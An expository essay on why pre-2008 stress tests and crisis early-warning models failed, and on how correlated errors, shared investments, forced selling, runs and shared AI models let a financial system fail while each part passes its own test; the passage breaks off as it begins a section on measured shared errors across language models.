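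OFHEO's model of loan defaults was out of date because it was fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted. To separate the effect of the outdated model from the effect of the chosen scenario, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. At the end of 2007, it still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years, but about 2% did.

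Refitting the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. In data from before 2000, borrowers whose loans exceeded 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In newer data, the ratio had risen to 16 by the end of 2008.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO used the path of house prices between 1984 and 1993 in the region that includes Texas, where prices fell by 11% from their peak. Nationally, prices fell by 18% after 2006. Frame and colleagues consider this difference forgivable, since few people expected such a large fall and a test that guards against every conceivable disaster would cost too much. They are more critical of the timing, because prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first two and a half years before they started to fall. Borrowers are most likely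 to default in the first few years of a loan, so the early rise protected new loans when they were most vulnerable.

The test also assumed that the companies would make no new loans. A test in 2005 therefore left out much of the eventual damage, because more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

As a result, expected fee income exceeded expected losses until the beginning of 2008, and this part of the business seemed to need no capital to survive the scenario. The law still required at least 0.45%. Frame and colleagues calculated when the stress test would have required more than this minimum if OFHEO had used a better model, a harsher scenario or both. The "extra variables" are credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices.

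| Default model | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Refitted, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last column relies on hindsight, because its scenario is the crash itself. The middle column is fairer to the regulator and suggests that better use of the available data would have given a warning roughly nine to fifteen months earlier. Local unemployment and county-level prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and loan documentation made little difference.

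Even the best version of OFHEO's stress test would have given a late warning. In 2005 it would still have shown that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed no capital to survive the exact crash that later ruined them. Frame and colleagues find this result implausible and blame the test's assumption of no new loans. Once prices turned, the required capital would have risen sharply. OFHEO would then have had to make the companies raise large sums quickly or lend less, which could have made the crisis worse.

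OFHEO had practical reasons for leaving the test unchanged. The law required it to publish the full model, including its parameters, which made every change slow and cumbersome. GAO had also advised in 2002 against adding future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. The objection was reasonable, but leaving out future loans was also an assumption that turned out to be very bad.

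### Stress tests of whole banking systems

OFHEO tested two companies, while central banks and the IMF ran macro stress tests, which cover all or much of a banking system. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, reported that they knew of no such test that had identified the build-up of weaknesses before the crisis. The IMF's reassuring report on Iceland in August 2008 was typical.

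In a standard stress test, one model estimates how a shock such as a recession affects the economy, and others use that estimate to project loan defaults and bank losses. Most models left out banks' reactions, such as forced selling and cuts in lending, or represented them with simple rules. In their equations, doubling the shock also roughly doubled the damage, which may be adequate for small disturbances but not for a panic.

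Borio and colleagues argue that this structure misses what makes a financial system unstable. An unstable system breaks down after a shock of ordinary size. A model without strong reactions produces a breakdown only after an enormous shock, and the organisers may then reject the scenario as unrealistic.

New financial products made the problem worse, because nobody had data on how they behaved in a crisis. Before 2007, analysts often assumed that a mortgage security would behave like a company bond with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues tested this assumption with a scenario that began in February 2007. They applied the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and assumed that the prices of the other bonds fell three times as much as in their worst year since 1990. The mortgage securities still did much worse in reality than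 in the test at every rating except AAA, the highest.

In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann examined whether scenarios based on past data would have been severe enough to match real crises. For each of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, the earliest from 1974, they built a simple model of economic growth using only data from before the crisis. They then applied the worst shock in that country's data to the model and compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one.

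The real fall was larger than the scenario's in 29 of the 43 cases, including all 11 crises that began in 2007 or 2008, although several of those countries had been through earlier crises. The scenario was too mild in 36% of cases when growth had been low in the previous three years, and in 83% when it had been high.

These simulations measure the severity of scenarios, not bank losses, and use a very basic model of growth. A longer history might also have helped, since the crisis in Britain was not unusual compared with records of economic growth going back to 1857, but it is hard to know how relevant a nineteenth-century recession is to modern banks. The study still shows why "severe but plausible", the usual rule for choosing scenarios, is difficult to apply in good times, because people judge what is plausible by what they have experienced.

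A stress test run during a boom starts from figures that make banks look safe. Banks report high profits and few bad loans, and rising asset prices make their debts look small. Borio and colleagues call this the "paradox of financial instability", because the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. They also doubt that anyone would have believed a realistic scenario. Before the crisis, banks charged each other about 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than the expected overnight rate for longer loans. During the crisis, the gap exceeded 3 percentage points. A tester who had proposed that figure in 2006 would have had no recent precedent to support it.

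Stress tests work better once a crisis has started, because the weaknesses are visible and people take bad scenarios seriously. The usual example is the 2009 American test of the 19 largest banks, which observers widely credited with reducing uncertainty about the banks. But Frame and colleagues point out that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money itself. It is therefore hard to separate the calming effect of the test from that of the promise.

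### The dispute over early-warning models

Early-warning models avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to imagine a particular disaster. But researchers disagree on how well the models work. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) mostly failed to explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found that a clear statistical signal often precedes a country's crisis.

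Rose and Spiegel studied 107 countries. Since there is no direct measure of how severe a crisis is, they treated severity as a hidden quantity and estimated it from four things that they could observe in each country: changes in economic output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Their model has two equations:

yᵢⱼ = βⱼξᵢ + υᵢⱼ

ξᵢ = γxᵢ + ζᵢ

In the first equation, ξᵢ is the hidden severity of the crisis in country i, yᵢⱼ is one of the four observed changes, and βⱼ measures how closely that change follows the severity. In the second equation, xᵢ is a possible cause and γ is its effect. The last term in each is random error.

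The study covered more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and foreign debt. Most were tested one at a time, controlling for each country's population and income. Only the rise in share prices before the crisis was a robust predictor. Countries that borrowed heavily from abroad or held few foreign reserves also tended to suffer more, but these results were less reliable. House prices made no clear difference. Even the share price result may be due to chance, because testing 60 irrelevant causes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives on average.

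Rose and Spiegel considered this a bad sign for early-warning models because their own task was easier than a forecaster's. They already knew that a crisis had happened and which countries it had hit, while a forecaster would also have to predict the date.

Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A financial crisis began in 4% of the 1,281 country-years (one country observed for one year) in their main analysis. They counted an event as a crisis if bank shares fell by more than 30% and banks failed widely, or if people withdrew short-term funding from banks in a severe panic.

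Credit growth alone was only a modest predictor of crises, but it was a much stronger one when asset prices rose at the same time. Greenwood and colleagues placed a country in the "red zone" if its credit growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its rise in asset prices was in the top third. For businesses, this meant that debt had grown by more than 9% of national output and share prices had risen by roughly 30% after inflation. For households, it meant that debt had grown by more than 7.6% of output and house prices had risen by roughly 14%.

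| Situation | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 45% | 55% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 37% | 63% |
| Neither credit nor asset prices growing fast | – | About 7% | About 93% |

In the two red-zone rows, the last column shows the false-alarm rate. More than half of the warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years. The indicator also missed the 36% of crises that had no business or household signal in the preceding three years.

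Some of the false alarms were early warnings. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because no crisis followed within three years. A government that acted on them would have faced several years of complaints that it was damaging a healthy housing market, but it would also have had time to do something useful.

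Greenwood and colleagues knew about the 2008 crisis when they chose their indicators, so hindsight may have helped them. But their results were similar when they calculated the thresholds using only earlier data, and when they ended the sample before the crisis. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had also reported in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises in 34 countries. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be just a product of hindsight, although the exact percentages are less certain because the sample contains only about 50 crises, many of which began together in 2007 and 2008.

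The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Greenwood and colleagues compared boom years with ordinary years, while Rose and Spiegel compared countries during one worldwide crisis. A comparison between countries will not reveal a danger that affects every country at once.

In 2007 Germany was nowhere near the business or household red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in the business one and slightly more than a third were in the household one. When Greenwood and colleagues added these worldwide figures to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years rose to 37%, and it did have a crisis in 2008. The 2006 estimate for the United States, which had a large boom at home, was 51%. A country in the red zone is normally five or six times as likely to have a crisis as a country in calm conditions, but by these estimates the United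 States was less than one and a half times as likely to have one as Germany. Such a small gap is hard to detect in data from a single year.

Rose and Spiegel deliberately left out the spread of trouble between countries and recognised that this might explain their results. Their measure of severity also gives some odd results. On it, Japan appears to have suffered little, partly because the yen rose as investors unwound earlier trades, even though Japan's economy shrank sharply in late 2008 and early 2009.

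The evidence suggests that credit booms can show when the risk of a crisis is unusually high, but give much less guidance on where or in which year one will strike. This can still be enough to justify action. Suppose tighter lending rules would reduce the damage from a crisis by a quarter. If the chance of a crisis is 40%, the rules are worthwhile as long as they cost less than 10% of the damage a crisis would do without them. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms are extremely, perhaps implausibly, expensive. However, their estimates don't show how well any particular policy would work.

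### Why rare events are hard to score

Lehman's analysts gave the meltdown a 5% chance, and it happened. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this does not prove the analysts wrong. It does count against them when compared with a forecaster who had said 25%, because that forecaster gave the meltdown five times the probability. But the comparison is unfair if the forecaster was picked after the meltdown.

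Calm years are even less informative. Suppose one forecaster says every year that the chance of a crisis is 1%, and another says 4%. The chance of 25 years without a crisis is about 78% (0.99²⁵) if the first is right and about 36% (0.96²⁵) if the second is right, so 25 calm years favour the first forecaster by only about 2.2 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 98 calm years.

A crisis is four times as likely under the second forecast, so a single crisis outweighs the evidence from about 45 calm years. If one came after the 25 years of calm, the evidence would switch to favouring the second forecaster, but by less than 2 to 1.

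The Brier score also hardly separates a forecaster who puts the annual risk of a crisis at 1% from one who puts it at 4%. Suppose 4% is correct and there is one crisis in 25 years, as expected. Their average scores are 0.0393 and 0.0384 (lower is better), although the first forecaster has underestimated the risk by a factor of four. If an organisation reviews its forecasters every few years, the one who says 1% will usually look slightly better, because most review periods will contain no crisis.

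A sample of 42 countries yields 98 country-years in less than two and a half years, which is why Greenwood and colleagues could estimate probabilities that they could not have estimated from any single country's history. But the calculation treats each country as a separate trial, and crises tend to hit several countries at once. The world has only one history, so a worldwide crisis is much harder to study this way than a national one.

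Danielsson makes a related point about the models banks use to measure daily risk, which are fitted to frequent events and then used to judge very rare ones. A model based on a thousand trading days covers about four years. A loss that occurs on one day in 100 will appear about ten times in that period, which is enough for a rough estimate. But if crises begin in 4% of years, there is an 85% chance that none will begin in those four years. The model can still estimate the risk of a crisis, but only by extrapolating from ordinary bad days. Borio and colleagues cite Danielsson's work when they warn that such models tend to break down in the situations they are supposed to cover.

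A probability also does not measure the size of a loss, and collecting more data would not solve that problem. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, discuss this in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A binary forecast answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether house prices will fall, while an investor's exposure depends on how far they fall and how much money is at stake. Taleb and Tetlock argue that someone can be good at binary forecasting and still be ruined by their exposure, because one extreme event may cost more than all the others combined.

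Standard & Poor's and Bank A disagreed about the losses that a fall in American house prices would cause, with one expecting more than twice the losses of the other from the same fall. Suppose a forecasting tournament in 2005 had asked both whether prices would fall within three years, and both had answered 5%. They would have received the same score, which would have given investors no reason to trust Bank A's loss estimates over the agency's. The same would be true whether the forecasters were people or AI systems.

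Organisers can partly fix this by asking about several sizes of loss, for example whether subprime securities will lose more than 5%, 10% or 20%. The answers give a rough picture of the exposure. But the largest losses are the rarest, so there is the least evidence for testing the forecasts that matter most.

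## Why a system can fail when each part passes its test

Newer data and harsher scenarios would have improved several of the tests that failed before 2008. But even a perfect test of a single bank would have missed the part of the danger that came from how banks resembled and reacted to one another. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* uses the phrase "fallacy of composition" for the belief that a financial system is stable if each of its members is stable. Economists and computer scientists have modeled several ways this belief can be wrong, though each model depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real market.

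### Two loans that default together

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) uses an example with two bonds to explain how banks made apparently safe securities out of risky loans. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. Otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do.

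If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and the bank has turned half of a risky pool into something that looks very safe. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than the bonds. Each bond's own risk is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew it exactly still could not tell which figure was right.

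The missing piece of information is the default correlation:

ρ = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the chance that a given bond defaults, and b is the chance that both do. A correlation of 0 means the defaults are independent, and 1 means they always coincide.

| Default correlation | Junior claim fails | Senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
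| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two figures in each row add up to 20%, because correlation does not change the expected loss on the pool. Higher correlation shifts some of that loss from the junior claim to the senior one, which investors had bought for its safety.

Rating agencies had more than a century of experience judging companies' bonds one at a time, which did not require knowing whether defaults would coincide. Rating the new securities did require this, and small errors had large effects. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. They divided each pool into three claims, then combined the 40 middle claims into a new pool and divided that too, as banks often did with mortgage securities. The middle claim on the new pool earned the top rating, AAA. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 7.5%, the bonds fell two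 notches, from BB+ to BB−, while the AAA claim fell to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the claim's expected payoff by a quarter but left the bonds' expected payoff unchanged.

Real mortgage pools often contained loans from the same areas and the same years, which made the loans more likely to default together. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA-rated claims of this general kind in 2007, and the rating agencies later cut 27 of them to junk.

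### Two AI models that check each other

The same arithmetic applies when one AI model checks another. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a firm accepts an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent, the firm accepts 82% of the answers, and about 1.2% of those are wrong. If the models always make the same mistakes, it accepts every answer, and 10% are wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. Researchers have begun to measure these correlations in real models. A firm that sees its models agree more often may think they have become more reliable, even if they have only started to share more of the same mistakes.

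Models trained on shared data can make the same errors, even if each is very accurate overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that all of a group of models misjudge the same person. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular loan applicant, depending on which sample of data its developers used. Five models trained on separate samples would all misjudge the applicant only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Five copies of one model would do so 20% of the time, so applying to five banks that use that model gives the applicant no better chance of a correct decision than applying to one.

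Cohen and colleagues trace some of these joint errors to gaps in the data. Suppose a group of creditworthy people with an unusual background makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on such a sample may then reject the whole group, but this lowers each model's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Retraining the models from different random starting points helps with errors caused by randomness in training, but does little when the sample lacks the necessary examples. Increasing the sample to 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

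Mortgage analysts who relied on national house prices before 2006 had a similar gap in their data, which contained no year of falling prices.

### Why a larger panel may not help

Organisations often average the opinions of many experts or models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose N forecasters each make errors that average zero and have variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average forecast is:

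(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the variance is 1 for one forecaster and 0.55 for ten, whereas ten independent forecasters would reach 0.1. However many forecasters are added at this correlation, the variance never falls below 0.5, which is the variance for two independent forecasters.

The formula assumes that every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, which is a simplification. It also assumes that no forecaster is consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. If all the forecasters underestimate a risk by the same amount, averaging does not remove the error, and their close agreement makes it harder to notice.

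Danielsson sees this problem in financial supervision, where a supervisor's job is partly to combine information from many banks and find dangers that no single bank can see. If the supervisor and the banks all use the same AI model, anything the model fails to detect will also be missing from the combined information. The supervisor may then take the banks' matching reports as evidence that nothing is missing.

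### Safer banks, but the same investments

Banks that reduce their own risks can also become more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two investments and two banks, each bank able to absorb a loss of 8% of its assets. Each year, each investment has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 10% and a 2% chance of losing 30%, independently of the other.

If each bank puts everything into a different investment, each fails 10% of the time. If both split their money equally between the two, a 10% loss on one investment costs each bank only 5%, and both survive. They fail only if one investment loses 30% or both lose 10%.

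| What the banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One investment each, both different | 10% | 1% |
| The same two investments | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Two investments each, all four different | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Moving from the first row to the second more than halves each bank's risk, and a test of either bank alone would show only this improvement. But the move also makes a joint failure more than four times as likely. If two banks failing together did only twice the damage of one, the change would still be worthwhile, because there would be fewer failures overall. The change becomes harmful if a joint failure does more than five times the damage of a single one.

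Wagner (2010) reached the general form of this result in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*. Spreading risks makes each institution safer but systemic crises more likely, and if such crises carry extra costs, the best amount of diversification may be very low. Beale and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. Regulators want banks to hold different assets from one another, but each bank has good reasons to diversify in much the same way as the others.

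The banks can avoid this problem by diversifying in different ways, as in the third row of the table. This requires enough unrelated investments for all of them. In a worldwide recession, most investments lose money at once, so diversifying differently helps less.

Regulation can have a similar side effect. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010) compares a model banking system with and without a capital requirement. With the requirement, each bank takes less risk, but the banks are more closely linked. The model is static, so it cannot show how such links develop over time.

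### Reactions that enlarge a shock

In the cases so far, the institutions fail together because the same event hits them all, not because they affect one another. With endogenous risk, their own reactions cause much of the damage.

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) explains the idea with London's Millennium Bridge. The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000 and soon swayed so violently that some people had to cling to the rails. It then stayed closed for more than 18 months. The engineers had designed it to carry the weight of a large crowd, but had presumably ignored the sideways force of footsteps, which is only about a tenth of the vertical force and cancels out when people walk at random. The chance that a thousand people would walk in step by accident is practically zero.

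But when the bridge moved slightly, everyone on it shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance. This pushed the bridge further, so they had to adjust again. In later tests, the movement increased only a little with each extra person up to 156, then sharply when ten more joined. Testing one pedestrian, or the bridge without pedestrians, would not have revealed this.

Forced selling can destabilise a market in the same way. Suppose that whenever prices fall by 1%, a firm has to sell enough to lower them by another 0.09%. If there are n such firms, an initial fall of s ends as a fall of:

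s / (1 − 0.09n)

With one firm, an initial fall of 2% ends at about 2.2%. With five firms it ends at 3.6%, and with ten at 20%. With twelve, the fall continues until something outside the model stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading. An examiner who looked at any one of these firms would find the same 0.09% and have little reason to worry. The formula assumes that firms respond in proportion to the fall and that nobody steps in to buy, so it shows how the process works but cannot predict the size of a real crash.

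Danielsson and Shin's main historical example is the stock market crash of October 1987. To limit losses, many funds used portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell and buying them as prices rose. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, only about 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell about 10%. Under their models, the funds should have sold around $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion. When trading opened on Monday, there was a large backlog of sales and far too few buyers.

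The strategy works for a fund small enough to sell without affecting the price. A test of one fund against past prices could therefore have gone well without helping to predict what would happen when many funds used the strategy.

Danielsson and Shin compare standard risk management to studying a roulette wheel, where the gamblers' bets don't affect the result. They think markets are more like poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. In calm periods the difference hardly matters, so a model that treats a market as roulette can have a good record until a crisis begins.

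More recent rules for automated trading also focus on single firms. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes requirements that firms limit their orders, test and monitor their algorithms, and be able to halt trading in an emergency. These measures can stop a faulty algorithm, but portfolio insurance worked as designed and caused harm because so many funds used it at once.

### Runs and the speed of AI

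A bank run is a coordination problem, meaning each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose ten people have each lent a bank $10. The bank has used the $100 to make loans that will bring in $105 next year but would fetch only $70 if sold today. If everyone waits, each lender receives $10.50. If everyone demands their money now, the bank can repay seven lenders, and the other three get nothing.

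A lender who expects the others to wait should wait too, but one who expects them to run should run too, because a 70% chance of getting $10 back is better than nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the loans are equally sound in each. An inspector who examined only the quality of the bank's loans could not tell which would occur.

Danielsson, drawing on work with Andreas Uthemann, applies this reasoning to AI systems that manage banks' cash and funding. A bank tries to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it cares mainly about survival. When a shock arrives, it must decide whether to stay in the market or get out. Staying is right unless a crisis follows. Since a crisis is more likely if most banks get out, each bank tries to work out what the others will do and to do it first.

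A bank that acts early can avoid large losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, according to Danielsson. Credit Suisse and Nomura, the slowest, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

AI systems can assess a shock and act on it much faster than people. Danielsson and Macrae, writing for the European finance forum SUERF, predict that crises that once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours, which might leave central banks too little time to lend to banks in trouble. This could make crises more frequent, because a system that predicts help will come too late has more reason to join a run. If the systems keep learning from market movements, they may also train one another to respond similarly, even if no designer planned it.

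The speed could also help. If the AI systems judge that a shock is minor, they may hold their positions or buy, and the market will absorb it. The theory therefore predicts faster and more uniform reactions, which could be good or bad. It assumes that banks let AI make these decisions with little human delay. Danielsson and Macrae acknowledge that nobody knows how such systems would behave in a crisis, so "minutes or hours" is a forecast. Researchers have started to study the question in simulated markets.

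### When everyone uses the better algorithm

An algorithmic monoculture can do harm without any shock or panic. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

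If two firms use the same hiring algorithm and it underrates an excellent candidate, both may miss her. A separate evaluator at one firm would give her another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both relied on their own evaluators.

Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a human evaluator and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator, because an independent opinion is valuable. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some point in between, the two options are equally good for the firm. It would still be better off if its rival used a human, who would more often leave the best candidate behind, so both firms would do better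 if both used humans than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm has a reason to adopt it, but both end up with weaker hires than if both had used humans.

The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list must be better, on average, than that list's second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in several standard models of how people and algorithms make errors, but not all. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In an example with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an independent one of equal accuracy.

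The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three candidates and bell-shaped errors, the firms' hires can be about 4% less valuable in total than if both firms had used humans. In an example with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculated how bad the result could be in a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. They call this reassuring, although losing half the value would be serious. The guarantee also assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the advice is systematically biased, the guarantee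 weakens, and with extreme bias there is no limit on the loss.

These models show that an accuracy test can correctly identify the best algorithm for each firm and still be a poor guide to what all the firms should use. They concern the quality of ordinary decisions, so they cannot show how much damage a shared algorithm would do in a financial crisis.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Beliefs about a market affect what people buy and sell, whereas weather forecasts, as Danielsson and Shin point out, do not affect the weather. A published warning about a market can therefore prevent or cause the crisis it predicts.

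If a government acts whenever forecasters put the chance of a crisis at 20% or more, and its action reduces the chance from 40% to 10%, then no published forecast can be correct. Any forecast of 20% or more will prompt the government to act, which lowers the chance to 10%, and any forecast below 20% will leave the chance at 40%.

Suppose that lenders abandon a bank whenever the published chance of its failure is 20% or more. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if they stay and a 90% chance if they leave. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would be correct once published, so the forecaster's choice between them determines the bank's risk. No one could tell from a good record alone whether the forecaster had foreseen failures or caused them.

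Forecasters can avoid the first problem by publishing two figures, one for what happens if the government acts and one for what happens if it doesn't. But only one situation will occur, so nobody can check the other figure. This also makes past warnings harder to judge. Some credit booms counted as false alarms in the crisis statistics may have ended safely because a government took the danger seriously.

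Even a safety test can add to the pressure it is meant to measure. British life insurers had to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After a sharp fall, an insurer close to failing this test might have had to sell shares, which would have pushed the market lower. The authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and relaxed it in the summer of 2002, when share prices fell again.

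False information can have the same effects. In 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and claimed that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until people discovered the fraud. Danielsson warns that a convincing fake video about a failing bank could now start a run before anyone had time to check it.

Officials therefore have an honest reason to be careful about public warnings, but that reason does not explain the IMF's failure before 2008, because its confidential briefings were also mild.

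### The case for shared models

Sharing a model is sensible if the model is good enough. In the earlier example of correlated forecasters, the variance of their average could never fall below 0.5, however many there were, so a single shared model with a variance of 0.4 would be more accurate. In the example of the bank with ten lenders, a trusted and accurate report that the loans were sound might persuade every lender to wait.

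Raghavan himself later argued that critics had exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) compared three ways of hiring in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. In the first, all the firms used the same imperfect estimate of each candidate's quality. In the second, each firm had its own, equally imperfect estimate. In the third, all the firms used the average of those separate estimates. The average produced the best hires, the separate estimates came a close second, and the single estimate did worst. Variety helped in this simulation because it provided more information, and a shared system that pooled that information kept the benefit.

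Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone would build such a system, because someone would have to pay for all the separate assessments. They also note that human decision-makers are less varied than critics tend to assume. Hiring managers, for example, commonly overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

They reject the common claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose. This argument is convincing when the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker for loans if banks approve everyone above a certain score, because a second opinion can then lead to more approvals. It does not apply to bank failures, since nothing fixes how many banks can fail.

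For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most convincing objection is that a shared system may stop learning. A hiring platform that underrates someone stops showing that person to employers, so it never gets evidence that its rating was wrong.

People can also adjust when others use the same algorithm. If every firm interviews the same top-scoring candidates, most of the interviews are wasted. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve greatly when firms account for this instead of simply following the ranking. A firm that expects many others to pursue the same candidates does better by looking elsewhere, which reduces the crowding. But when lenders expect a run, each does better by pulling out first, which makes the run worse. Evidence that firms cope well with a shared hiring algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how banks would cope with a shared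 trading model.

Similarity has another advantage in finance. *The broadening of activities in the financial system* (2006) argues that institutions with similar activities have less need to share risks with one another, which reduces the harm they can do to each other and the need to regulate them. Danielsson and Macrae disagree, arguing that a system of more varied institutions absorbs shocks better. Both positions are based on reasoning about how institutions behave rather than measurements of crises.

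Variety is also expensive. According to Danielsson, running a frontier AI model costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars and probably billions, so most banks will buy access to somebody else's. Banks could instead download cheaper models and run them themselves, but developers train those on much the same data, so a bank might accept a weaker model and still get errors similar to everyone else's.

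The choice is similar to the one facing the two banks with two investments. Sharing an accurate model usually reduces errors, but everyone using it makes the remaining ones at the same time. When mistakes do only local damage, as with misfiled documents, having fewer of them is clearly better. For decisions such as whether to withdraw funding from other banks, it may be worth accepting more individual mistakes to avoid a joint one.

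### What no test of a single part can reveal

If two bonds each default 10% of the time, the chance that both default could be anything from 0% to 10%. It is 0% if one defaults only when the other survives, and 10% if they always default together. Measuring each bond's default rate more accurately cannot narrow that range, because every figure in it is consistent with both rates being 10%. Likewise, knowing the error rates of two AI models is not enough to work out how often both will be wrong at once.

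| Mechanism | What a test of one part can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | How often one model is wrong, and on which cases | Whether other models are wrong on the same cases |
| Similar diversification | One bank's investments and its chance of failure | How many other banks hold the same investments |
| Forced selling | How much one firm sells when prices fall | How many others sell, and how far their combined sales move prices |
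| Runs | What one lender does if it expects others to leave | What the lenders actually expect of one another |
| Algorithmic monoculture | One algorithm's accuracy and blind spots | How many firms use it, and what their own evaluators would have noticed |

Testing single parts still provides some of the necessary information. If testers know that every bank uses the same model, testing that model can show how all the banks will first respond to a shock. To predict what happens next, the testers also need to know how the banks' sales will affect prices and how the model will respond to those prices.

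Runs are the hardest case. Even if a supervisor knew from individual tests exactly what each of the ten lenders would do for every possible belief about the others, there would still be two stable outcomes, and the tests would not show which would occur.

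## Measurements of shared errors across AI models

To measure how often two models are wrong together, researchers have to give both the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Much of the data already exists, because public leaderboards test every model on identical questions. Since 2025, several groups have used these records and found a lot of overlap in errors, even between models from different companies. The amount depends on the type of question and on how much overlap is attributed to chance.

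### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 CVs matched each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

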